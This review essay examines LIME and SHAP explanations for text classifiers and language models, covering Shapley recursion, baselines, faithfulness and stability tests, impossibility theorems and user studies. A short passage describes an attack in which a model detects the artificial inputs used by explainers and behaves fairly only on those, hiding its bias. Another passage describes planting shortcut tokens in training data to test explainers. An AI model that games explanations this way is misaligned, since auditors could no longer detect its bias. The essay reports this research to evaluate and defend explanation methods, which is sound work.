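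The method is widely used, but its mathematics had little documentation. *ShapBPT* (2026), a paper about images, writes out the recursion because no published formulation seemed to exist. Fulop's master's thesis, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), argues that the library should call its output Winter values, a later extension of Owen values, because its groups are nested inside other groups, though the scores are the same under either name.

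Grouping words can change their scores. One of Fulop's examples has three features, two of which are interchangeable. A text version would be a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "acting" and either "terrible" or "awful", and 0 otherwise. For "terrible awful acting", the Shapley values are 2/3 for "acting" and 1/6 for each of the other words. If the tree puts "terrible" and "awful" on one branch, that branch and "acting" get 1/2 each, so the two adjectives get 1/4 each. Fulop finds the second set of scores more intuitive, but a tree with "awful" and "acting" on one branch would give different scores again.

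The scores within a group always add up to the group's own Shapley value, as *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains. Partition SHAP can therefore stop early and report one score for a whole branch. In the film reviews of SHAP's *text plot*, single words such as "lovable" and "impressive" have their own scores, while "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either" has one score for 13 tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads). In another review, a passage of 82 tokens has a single score of 1.306. A developer looking for a stray cue like "Posting" could miss it inside such a passage. When the software summarises many texts, it divides a passage's score equally among its tokens, which would give the cue the same credit as every word around it.

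### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that these explanations generally do not do what people want from them, because the game-theory setup does not match the questions users ask. Several of the disputes are about *v*(*S*), the output the classifier is supposed to give when words are absent.

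SHAP measures every word's score against the model's output for the fully masked text, which may not be neutral. SHAP's film-review demonstration prints this baseline for each of four reviews. Converted from log-odds, the baseline probability of a positive review is about 0.10 for three of them and 0.33 for the fourth. The model therefore classifies all four masked reviews as negative, so the word scores in even a mildly positive review must add up to a large positive total.

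Defenders can answer that every explanation needs a comparison. "Why 0.1?" makes sense only as "why 0.1 and not 0.5?", and the baseline provides the second number. This is a good reply when someone chose the baseline for a reason, such as to compare a newsgroup post with the same post minus its header. It is weaker when the baseline is just the software's default mask token.

SHAP scores for correlated words depend on how the missing words are filled in. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a post contains "Posting" and 0 otherwise, and that "Posting" and "Host" always occur together, in 22% of posts. Under Lundberg and Lee's conditional expectation, the presence of "Host" implies that "Posting" is present too, so in a post with both words each gets 0.39, although the classifier doesn't use "Host". The alternative is to keep "Host" and draw the rest of the words from other posts, ignoring the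 correlation. "Posting" then gets 0.78 and "Host" gets 0, but the classifier has to process posts that contain one word without the other, which never occur in the data.

The two choices give different scores for the same model and input, as a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen, Lundberg, Lee and a fourth researcher showed (cited in Nguyen, 2026, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*). Someone debugging a model usually needs the second choice, to find out which words the model uses. The first suits someone who wants to know which words carry information about the label.

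Software exists for both approaches. Standard Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent, and the software guide *general usage* describes an extension by Kjersti Aas and colleagues that drops this assumption. For text, this would mean estimating which words could plausibly fill each gap, much as LIME-LLM does with a language model. SHAP's documentation also offers Partition SHAP, which groups words in a tree. If "Posting" and "Host" are on one branch, the branch gets 0.78 regardless of how one handles the link between them. By default, though, the software builds the tree only from the text being explained, so the tree doesn't reflect which words go together across the training data. It would put the three parts of "NNTP-Posting-Host" close together, but not a poster's name and an address many lines away.

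**Unnatural texts.** Like LIME, SHAP runs the model on broken text, and Kernel SHAP gives much more weight than LIME does to copies with only one or two words left. Replacing the removed words with masks, as shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* does, still leaves the input unusual. BERT's original training masked about 15% of the tokens, far fewer than are masked in many of these copies.

A dishonest developer can exploit the odd inputs. Fulop describes an attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) demonstrated on tabular data. Their model detected inputs that looked artificial and behaved fairly on those, but was biased on real ones, so the explanation made it look fair. Partition SHAP makes the altered texts less odd by keeping more phrases whole, but it still masks half the text at the first fork.

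A word can have a Shapley value of 0 even if the classifier uses it. If the classifier in the example gave "good" 0.8 instead of 0.9, the word's two effects would be +0.3 and −0.3, and its Shapley value would be 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for features that are relevant to a prediction and above zero for irrelevant ones. Roughly, a feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem comes from averaging over all sets of features, including some that should not count.

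A Shapley value is a word's share of a numerical change in the model's output, not a test of logical relevance. A word that never changes the output is guaranteed to score zero, but other words can score zero too. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help a developer who takes a score near zero as proof that the model ignores a word.

Nguyen also reports a theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks, including detecting spurious features. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. Completeness is close to what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, one of SHAP's selling points. The theorem shows that these methods can fail,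 but experiments are needed to tell whether they fail on typical classifiers. It also gives no reason to prefer LIME, which falls outside the theorem only because its scores need not add up to the change in output.

### When the model writes text

Shapley's rule can only divide a number. For a classifier, the obvious number is the probability of a label. A model that writes a summary or a program produces text, so someone has to choose a number to explain and decide what to divide it among.

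The SHAP library's translation demonstration treats every output token as a separate prediction. A 21-token English sentence becomes a 20-token Spanish one, which makes 420 scores. The user clicks a Spanish word to see which English words raised its score. This works for translation, where output words often have a counterpart in the input, but few people could read a table of these scores for a page of text.

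*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool that explains models that write code from a description or describe existing code. It scores larger units, splitting the prompt into meaningful parts with a language model for descriptions and a parser for code. It then removes different combinations of parts, has the model write a new output each time, and measures how similar that output is to the original. The tool divides this similarity score, which ranges from 0 to 1, among the parts. It measures similarity with CodeBLEU for code, which compares wording, syntax and data flow, and with BERTScore for prose, which compares meaning.

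Scoring larger units takes much less computation. A 200-token prompt has 2²⁰⁰ combinations of tokens, but only 256 combinations of parts if FeatureSHAP divides it into eight.

Scores based on similarity to the original output don't measure its quality. If the generated program has a bug, a part of the prompt scores high for keeping the output close to the buggy version, whether or not that part caused the bug. To investigate the bug, a developer would need a different measure, such as the share of tests the program passes.

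Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by adding a nonsense sentence to prompts, for example one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed the same, so the sentence's correct score was close to zero. With three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and with GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP gave the nonsense very low scores, below those from random scoring or from a language model asked to assign scores. This shows that the tool can give a low score to a part that has no effect, but not that it ranks the useful parts correctly. In a survey, 37 engineers and researchers from the team's own academic network considered the explanations helpful, but this does not show that they improve debugging.

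*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose both the segments of the prompt and the rule for judging the answer, such as "contains 'no'". The tool removes segments, requests ten responses to each altered prompt and records the share that meet the rule. Kernel SHAP then divides this share among the segments. With ten responses the recorded share is a rough estimate, typically off by about 0.16 if the true share is 0.5. Ten segments have 1,024 combinations, and covering them all would take 10,240 responses, so the interactive version uses a smaller sample to save time.

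In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini must decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. It correctly answers no. When the user scores whole sentences, the top two contain the relevant facts but also other material. When the user scores phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately, the scores show that the model responds to those facts in particular. A measure of how well the scores predict the effect of removing or adding segments rises from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues point out that this measure is partly circular, because it alters the prompt the same way the explanation does.

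They also asked four machine-learning experts to choose the most helpful of three explanations. In 64% of comparisons, the experts preferred the one with segments marked by people. They preferred the one from an automatic method called MExGen in 28%, and the one from Partition SHAP in 8%. The sample is tiny and the experts reported only their preferences, but the results suggest that segments chosen by software may not suit the reader.

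Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes scores for generated text should include an "attribution contract" that states the number being explained, what stays fixed, which output is the target, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. The last item matters because a language model generates one token at a time, and its earlier tokens become part of its input. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", so they may get most of the credit, even if the question is which English word led to "noir" and the answer should be "black".

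Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating the first kind of score as an answer to the second kind of question. For example, a developer investigating an invented fact in a summary might find that nearly all the credit goes to the summary's own preceding words. This doesn't show that the source document had no part in the error. To check, the developer has to hold the generated words fixed and assign credit only to the source document.

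Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE, an open language model, with 120 factual questions. He used Integrated Gradients, which relies on the model's gradients, rather than LIME or SHAP. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. When he let only the prompt receive credit, the ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.63, and about half of the top five tokens were different.

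The choice of which number to explain mattered as much. Nguyen explained the same output token by its raw score (the logit), its probability and the logarithm of its probability. Although these three numbers always rank possible output tokens in the same order, the correlations between the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62. The same issue arises with SHAP on a classifier, since the library's film-review example explains log-odds while LIME explains probabilities. A developer comparing the two methods on one text should at least use both to explain the same number.

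In Nguyen's terms, FeatureSHAP and CafGa both have the model write a new answer for every altered prompt, which shows how the prompt affects what the model would write. Someone checking whether an instruction has any effect needs this information. A developer tracing one invented sentence needs to know how the prompt supports that particular answer, which would mean keeping the original answer and measuring how its probability changes as the prompt is altered.

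## What makes an explanation accurate, stable or merely convincing

LIME and SHAP can assign opposite signs to the word "good" in the same sentence even when both calculations are correct. A developer therefore can't choose between the two explanations by checking the arithmetic. Researchers instead judge explanations by their faithfulness, plausibility and stability.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

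*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the input text.

If the newsgroup classifier labels a post Atheism because of its header, an explanation that lists "Posting", "Host" and "Re" is faithful, even though it looks absurd. A developer who preferred an explanation that listed "God", "belief" and "atheists", because it looked more sensible, would miss the bug and release the faulty model.

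Tests that compare explanations with human annotations make the same mistake systematically. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from the same newsgroups. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. A test that scores the method against the annotator therefore marks it down for finding what a developer needs to know. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people may also make the reverse error and accept a wrong explanation because it highlights what they would have used themselves.

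Agreement between an explanation and human judgement is a reasonable test of faithfulness only if the model reaches its predictions the way people would, and the developer is trying to find out whether it does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human judgement or human-supplied labels to measure faithfulness.

They also warn that an explanation isn't necessarily faithful just because it helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon come to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

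Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A method that gave every word the same score would be stable but useless. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change a lot after a small edit, because adding "not" before "good" can reverse the prediction.

Nobody can directly observe a neural network's "true reasoning process" in terms of words, so every automatic test of faithfulness measures a proxy for it.

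### Removing the important words

The most common test deletes the words with the highest scores and runs the model again. It has two versions. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability when the top *k* words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k* words)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(the top *k* words alone)

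A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The sentiment classifier from the previous section gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative, "not" 0.6 and "good" 0.1. If an explanation ranks "not" first, its comprehensiveness for *k* = 1 is 0.8 and its sufficiency is 0.3. LIME and SHAP both rank "not" first, so they get the same scores even though they give "good" different signs.

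Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. Mardaoui and Garreau's artificial classifier breaks this assumption because it outputs 1 if a text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a text with all three words, LIME correctly ranks "food" first. Removing "food" leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the score a useless explanation would get. Keeping only "food" also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect score.

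Removal tests also share a weakness with the methods they evaluate: both run the model on broken text. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a large class of tests based on altered inputs, one can work out which explanation method gets the best possible score. Depending on how the test alters the input, that method is LIME, SHAP or the model's gradient (the rate at which the output changes as an input value changes). A high score may then mean only that the test and the method alter inputs in the same way.

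Remove and Retrain, a variant of the test, trains a new model on data without the top-ranked words, so that its training data includes texts with gaps. But the new model may rely on different words from the original. If "Posting" were removed, a newsgroup classifier could learn to use "Host" instead and stay just as accurate. The test would then make "Posting" look unimportant to the original model, even if that model relied on it.

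### Splicing documents together

Poerner and colleagues kept sentences intact by using a version of the pointing game, a test from image recognition. They shuffled sentences from test documents, joined them in groups of ten and had a classifier label each group. An explanation counted as a hit if its highest-scoring word came from a document whose correct label matched the classifier's prediction.

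One variant of LIME samples runs of one to six consecutive words instead of deleting words at random. Across five types of neural network, its best version scored 0.91 to 0.94 on restaurant and business reviews and 0.83 to 0.89 on newsgroup posts. The newsgroup result is more impressive because picking a word at random scores about 0.2 there, but nearly 0.7 on the reviews, which have only two labels.

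The pointing game assumes that the evidence for a label lies in text that carries that label. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as a positive review with a negative sentence in it. A worse exception for debugging occurs when the model has been misled, because the test then penalises a faithful explanation. Suppose a spliced document contains one sentence from an electronics post and one that mentions Kolstad from a medical post. If the classifier predicts electronics because of the name, a faithful explanation points to the medical sentence and scores a miss.

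A second test used unaltered sentences. The model had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the explanation counted as a hit if its top word was the verb's subject. On correct predictions, the LIME variant scored 0.62 to 0.67, about the same as always choosing the word just before the verb. Its samples were at most six words long, so it could not detect longer links. Success at finding topical words is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain how a model handles grammar.

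### Planting the answer

One direct way to check an explanation's accuracy is to explain a model whose important words are already known. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. This was good early evidence that LIME works, but these models are much simpler than BERT.

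Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, extended the idea to neural networks by planting bugs in their training data. They added examples in which special tokens determined the label. Depending on the dataset, the rule involved a single token, two tokens appearing together, or the order of two tokens. Real models learn similar rules. The paper cites research in which BERT largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

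To confirm that the models had learned the planted rules, the team tested them on texts where only the special tokens revealed the label. They scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

The table shows LIME's precision on BERT with 3,000 altered copies per text. Precision is the share of planted tokens that LIME ranks first for one-token rules, or in the first two places for the other rules.

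| Planted rule | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Token that needs a second token | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Order of two tokens | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

LIME nearly always finds a single decisive token, but it is less reliable when the rule involves two. A precision near 0.5 can mean that it ranks one token at the top and the other far down. One highly ranked token might be enough to make a developer suspicious if it is strange, but probably not if it is an ordinary word like "out".

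Settings also affected the results. With only 100 copies, precision for one-token rules on toxic comments fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Replacing words with an "unknown" token usually worked better than using BERT's mask token (SHAP's default), and deleting them (LIME's default) was worse on average than either. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, so these settings may affect SHAP differently.

The best method for BERT, also one of the simplest, scores a word by the length of its gradient vector. Its precision was 0.87 or higher in every test. Averaging the numbers in that vector instead gave a precision of 0.34 to 0.46 on the same models.

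Planted bugs are the most relevant of these tests for debugging because they resemble the faults developers look for and the right answer is known. But they are simpler than real bugs, since the planted tokens always determined the label, whereas a real model may combine a weak cue with dozens of legitimate words.

### Repeating the explanation

To measure stability, a developer can run LIME twice with different random seeds and compare the lists. A simple measure is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* words that two explanations have in common:

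feature agreement = |top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*

If two LIME runs on the same text each list six words and share four, their agreement is 0.67. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust both lists, since neither the model nor the text has changed. High agreement shows only that LIME drew enough altered copies of the text. A badly chosen kernel width would distort every run in the same way, so the lists could still agree.

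Another version of the test alters the text slightly and checks whether the explanation stays similar. It assumes that when a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it used similar reasoning for both. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test is hard to apply to language. A tester can brighten an image by 1%, but the smallest change to a sentence is a whole word or character, which may change its meaning.

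### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced feature agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* to compare different methods on the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for one prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable between methods.

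For text, the team trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in sequence, to sort news sentences into four topics. They compared the 11 words that LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods each ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of these top words. Across all the words, LIME's rankings had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods, and Kernel SHAP's had 0.2 to 0.4.

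The 10% figure overstates the disagreement. If one method ranks four words A, B, C, D and another ranks them E, A, B, C, the lists share three of their four words but have none in the same position. The correlations are more informative but still low. Random sampling is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because the team used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work had recommended.

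Attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces an absent feature and which altered inputs count as close. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that a feature relevant against one baseline can be irrelevant against another. In such cases both explanations can be faithful, as with LIME and SHAP on "not good". Disagreement points to an error only when the methods use the same settings and explain the same output value. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the same broken text can distort the results of two methods that both delete words.

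Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers conflicting explanations of a model that predicted reoffending from tabular data. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When explanations conflicted, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, which may reflect its reputation more than its accuracy in each case.

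### The impossibility theorems

The theorem that Nguyen cites against SHAP comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline average. The paper calls a method linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

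The user in the theorem wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly from its current value. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help. Someone looking for a spurious feature asks whether changing that feature affects the output at all.

The proof also requires the feature to have a range of values, with part of the baseline outside the small region the user asks about. The class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with different behaviour outside it, as neural networks can.

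In a model with one feature, completeness fixes the feature's score as the output at its current value minus the average output on the baseline. Suppose two models both output 0.9 at the current value and average 0.4 on the baseline. The score is 0.5 for both, even if one output is flat around the current value and the other rises steeply, so the score can't be used to tell how a small change in the feature would affect the output. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

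Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, for any rule a user applies to the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

When a user is deciding whether a feature matters, sensitivity is the chance that they say yes if it does, and specificity is the chance that they say no if it doesn't. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

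This is a worst-case result, so real models might be easier to explain. The paper checks this with neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost all tests. LIME and two gradient methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but no better than chance on images. None of the experiments used text.

Text also falls outside the theorem as proved. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous features and say that the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but in the usual explanation of a text, a word has only two values, present and absent. SHAP can still mislead here, as when "good" has a Shapley value of 0 in a classifier that uses it, but that particular failure does not follow from the theorem. The theorem limits what users can infer from complete and linear scores, and Sarpong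 and Commey read too much into it when they present it as proof that methods must disagree.

The paper proposes querying the model directly instead of using the scores. This can take many runs. Checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Text can require far fewer. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can delete it and run the classifier once more. The developer first needs a word to test, though, and a list of high-scoring words is one way to find one.

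### Judging explanations without a known answer

Outside experiments, developers rarely know which features a model uses. Rawal and colleagues designed a test called AXE for this situation. It takes the *n* highest-ranked features in an explanation and finds the examples in the dataset that are most similar to the explained example on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output on the explained example from the model's outputs on those similar examples. The explanation scores well if the prediction is right. AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs, so it avoids the assumptions built into LIME and SHAP.

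Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, a method for scoring explanations, on ten models built from credit and criminal justice data. Each model used the attack by Slack and colleagues, which makes a biased model appear fair in LIME or SHAP explanations. In all ten cases, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the attribute the model used than to those that named a decoy. One test based on altering the inputs did the same in seven cases, and another did so in three.

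AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses that feature. If "Posting" and "Host" always occur together, AXE gives them the same score even if the classifier ignores "Host". A developer deciding which word to remove would need to know which one the classifier uses. The experiments also used only tabular data, and the nearest-neighbour step may work less well on text, where few documents share many words.

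For models that generate text, Nguyen proposes that a test should follow the explanation's attribution contract by changing only the parts of the input that can receive credit and measuring the same number that the explanation divides among them. This rule prevents some unfair comparisons, but it does not show that the explanation that scores best on such a test will help anyone.

### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

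No one appears to have shown that an automatic score for LIME or SHAP on text predicts how well people perform with the explanations. The best evidence comes from images and is discouraging.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to test whether explanations helped them learn to predict an image classifier's outputs. Participants studied examples with or without explanations, then predicted the outputs for new images without seeing any explanations. The six methods compared did not include LIME or SHAP. Explanations helped in two of the three tasks. The methods' scores on a removal test did not reliably indicate how much they helped, and some of the least helpful methods scored highest. With six methods per task, the apparent negative relationship could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the positive relationship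 that developers of new methods usually assume.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) likewise found that automatic measures correlated poorly with the joint accuracy of people and an image classifier. Neither result proves that the removal tests fail to measure faithfulness, because an accurate explanation can still leave out what the user needs or be too complicated to use.

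Recent work evaluates explanations with models instead of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs and uses the improvement from explanations to estimate how useful they are to people. It justifies this by citing earlier research that found a positive correlation with human evaluations. However, a language model may predict the output without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) identifies for concept-based explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares SHAP scores put into words with models' own accounts of their answers, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. It leaves open how closely such judgements match human understanding.

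## Whether explanations help people predict or change a model's output

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict its outputs on new texts (forward simulation) or on altered versions of texts whose labels the person has already seen (counterfactual simulation). If explanations teach people about the model, people who have studied them should predict its outputs more accurately.

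### What a fair test requires

A badly designed simulation test can make a useless explanation look helpful. Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid the flaws they saw in earlier ones.

An explanation can reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. If a LIME display includes the surrogate's estimate of the model's output, anyone who sees the explanation of a test item can copy the label. SHAP scores also reveal the output, because the scores and the baseline add up to it. In a forward test, participants should therefore study explanations of some texts and then make predictions about others without seeing explanations. In a counterfactual test, they can keep the explanation of the original text, because the question is about a different text.

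Participants can also score well by ignoring the model and labeling the text themselves. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was right 81% of the time, so on a random sample of reviews, anyone who can tell praise from criticism would predict about 81% of its outputs. The test items therefore included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each label, which cut that strategy's expected score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, the altered text had a 50% chance of keeping the model's original label, so repeating that label would also score about 50%.

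A test also needs a baseline without explanations, because people learn something just from seeing examples of a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal measured each participant's accuracy before and after adding explanations to the same examples. Because participants answered the same questions twice, part of any gain could come from practice. But most explanations produced little or no gain, which suggests the practice effect was small.

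Finally, participants had to answer every question. If people can skip questions, the results favour explanations that apply to very few texts but give a clear answer for those.

### LIME on film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One model labelled single-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used census data such as age and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

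In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new items again. Besides LIME, the study covered Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule, and three methods by Hase and Bansal. One showed a similar training example (a prototype), one showed small edits that would change the label (a decision boundary), and one combined all the other methods.

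Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs on film reviews and 70.7% on income records. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with both types of test pooled and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (−8.6 to +10.6) | +11.25 (+2.4 to +20.1) |
| Anchors | +1.71 (−7.7 to +11.1) | +5.01 (−3.6 to +13.6) |
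| Prototype | +3.68 (−6.0 to +13.4) | +1.68 (−8.4 to +11.8) |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 (−15.2 to +11.3) | +5.27 (−4.8 to +15.4) |
| All combined | +3.80 (−7.3 to +14.9) | +0.33 (−10.0 to +10.6) |

Only LIME on income records made a statistically significant difference (p = .014). LIME's effect on film reviews was not significant (p = .834), but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 10, so LIME could still help or hurt with text. The study had 39 user tests across ten combinations of method and data, or about four people for each.

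The results do not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. The two estimates differ by about 10 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13. The success on income records is also the best of ten comparisons. Even if none of the explanations had any effect, there would be a roughly 13% chance of at least one p-value as low as .014. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) later tested both SHAP and LIME on text and found no significant gain from either.

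Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating (4.78) but the second-lowest change in accuracy. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether students did better on the items whose explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest link between ratings and accuracy is therefore possible, but a developer who picks an explanation method by asking users which one they like has no evidence that the method will help them.

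### Why text might be harder

Every record in the income data has the same features, so a student who reads 16 explanations sees age and education repeatedly and can learn which way each one shifts the prediction. Sixteen film reviews share few informative words, so a score for "bittersweet" in one review doesn't help a student predict the output for a review without that word. Some students also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to use it.

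In one of Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test items, the model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive scores that easily outweighed the −0.23 for "sucks", so a reader could work out that the label would stay the same. With LIME or the prototype, 5 of 6 responses were right, up from 3 of 6.

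The model also labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the label changed to negative. LIME's five scores were all smaller than 0.04 and its intercept was 0.91, which implies that the review would stay positive whatever happened to those words. No explanation method improved accuracy on this item. LIME had no score for "devoid" because it scores only words in the original text. It calculates scores by deleting words, so they poorly predict the effect of replacing them.

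Single words may also be too small a unit for a useful explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage, given their answer to a first. Telling it the most influential word, according to a SHAP-type method, changed the share of exactly correct predictions by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points. Telling it the most influential sentence raised that share by 10 to 17 points. The predictor was a language model and the task was question answering, so this is only a hint about people and classifiers, but developers can easily test it by scoring sentences instead of words.

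### Editing hotel reviews to change the label

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 crowd workers experiment on classifiers that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People can detect fake reviews only about 60% of the time, while a BERT classifier was right on 89.8%. Because people are bad at this task, the study largely avoids the problem of participants judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the model's output. It also means that they have few fixed ideas about which words should matter.

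For each review, a participant guessed the model's label, was shown it, and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident or changed its label. The model's output updated live as they typed. Edits could not change the experience described, so "My husband and I" could become "We", but participants could not add a complaint about the staff. During training, the display highlighted the words that the explanation scored as important and updated the highlights with each edit. Test reviews had no highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, which made it easier to remember what the highlights had shown. Over 20 training and 10 test reviews, participants saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

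The groups working with BERT differed only in the explanations they saw during training. One group saw none, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. The other two saw highlights from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT, using BERT's labels for 13,700 extra hotel reviews. The linear model gave each word a fixed weight and agreed with BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. One of these two groups also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each label.

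| Explanation in training | Labels predicted | Labels changed by editing, training | Labels changed by editing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Linear imitation's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Same weights plus cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved prediction. LIME did not improve editing either, even in training, when participants could see its highlights. Arora and colleagues estimated its effect on changed labels at test as −4.4 points, with an interval from −12.5 to +3.7. This is stronger evidence than the film-review result because the interval rules out a large benefit.

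The LIME group did pay attention to the highlights. Of their first word substitutions, 67% fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with the roughly 20% expected if they had ignored the highlights. Those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that Integrated Gradients or the linear imitation highlighted. In the planted-bug tests by Bastings and colleagues, LIME nearly always found a single decisive token, but a classifier of fake reviews probably relies on many weak cues, which are harder to rank.

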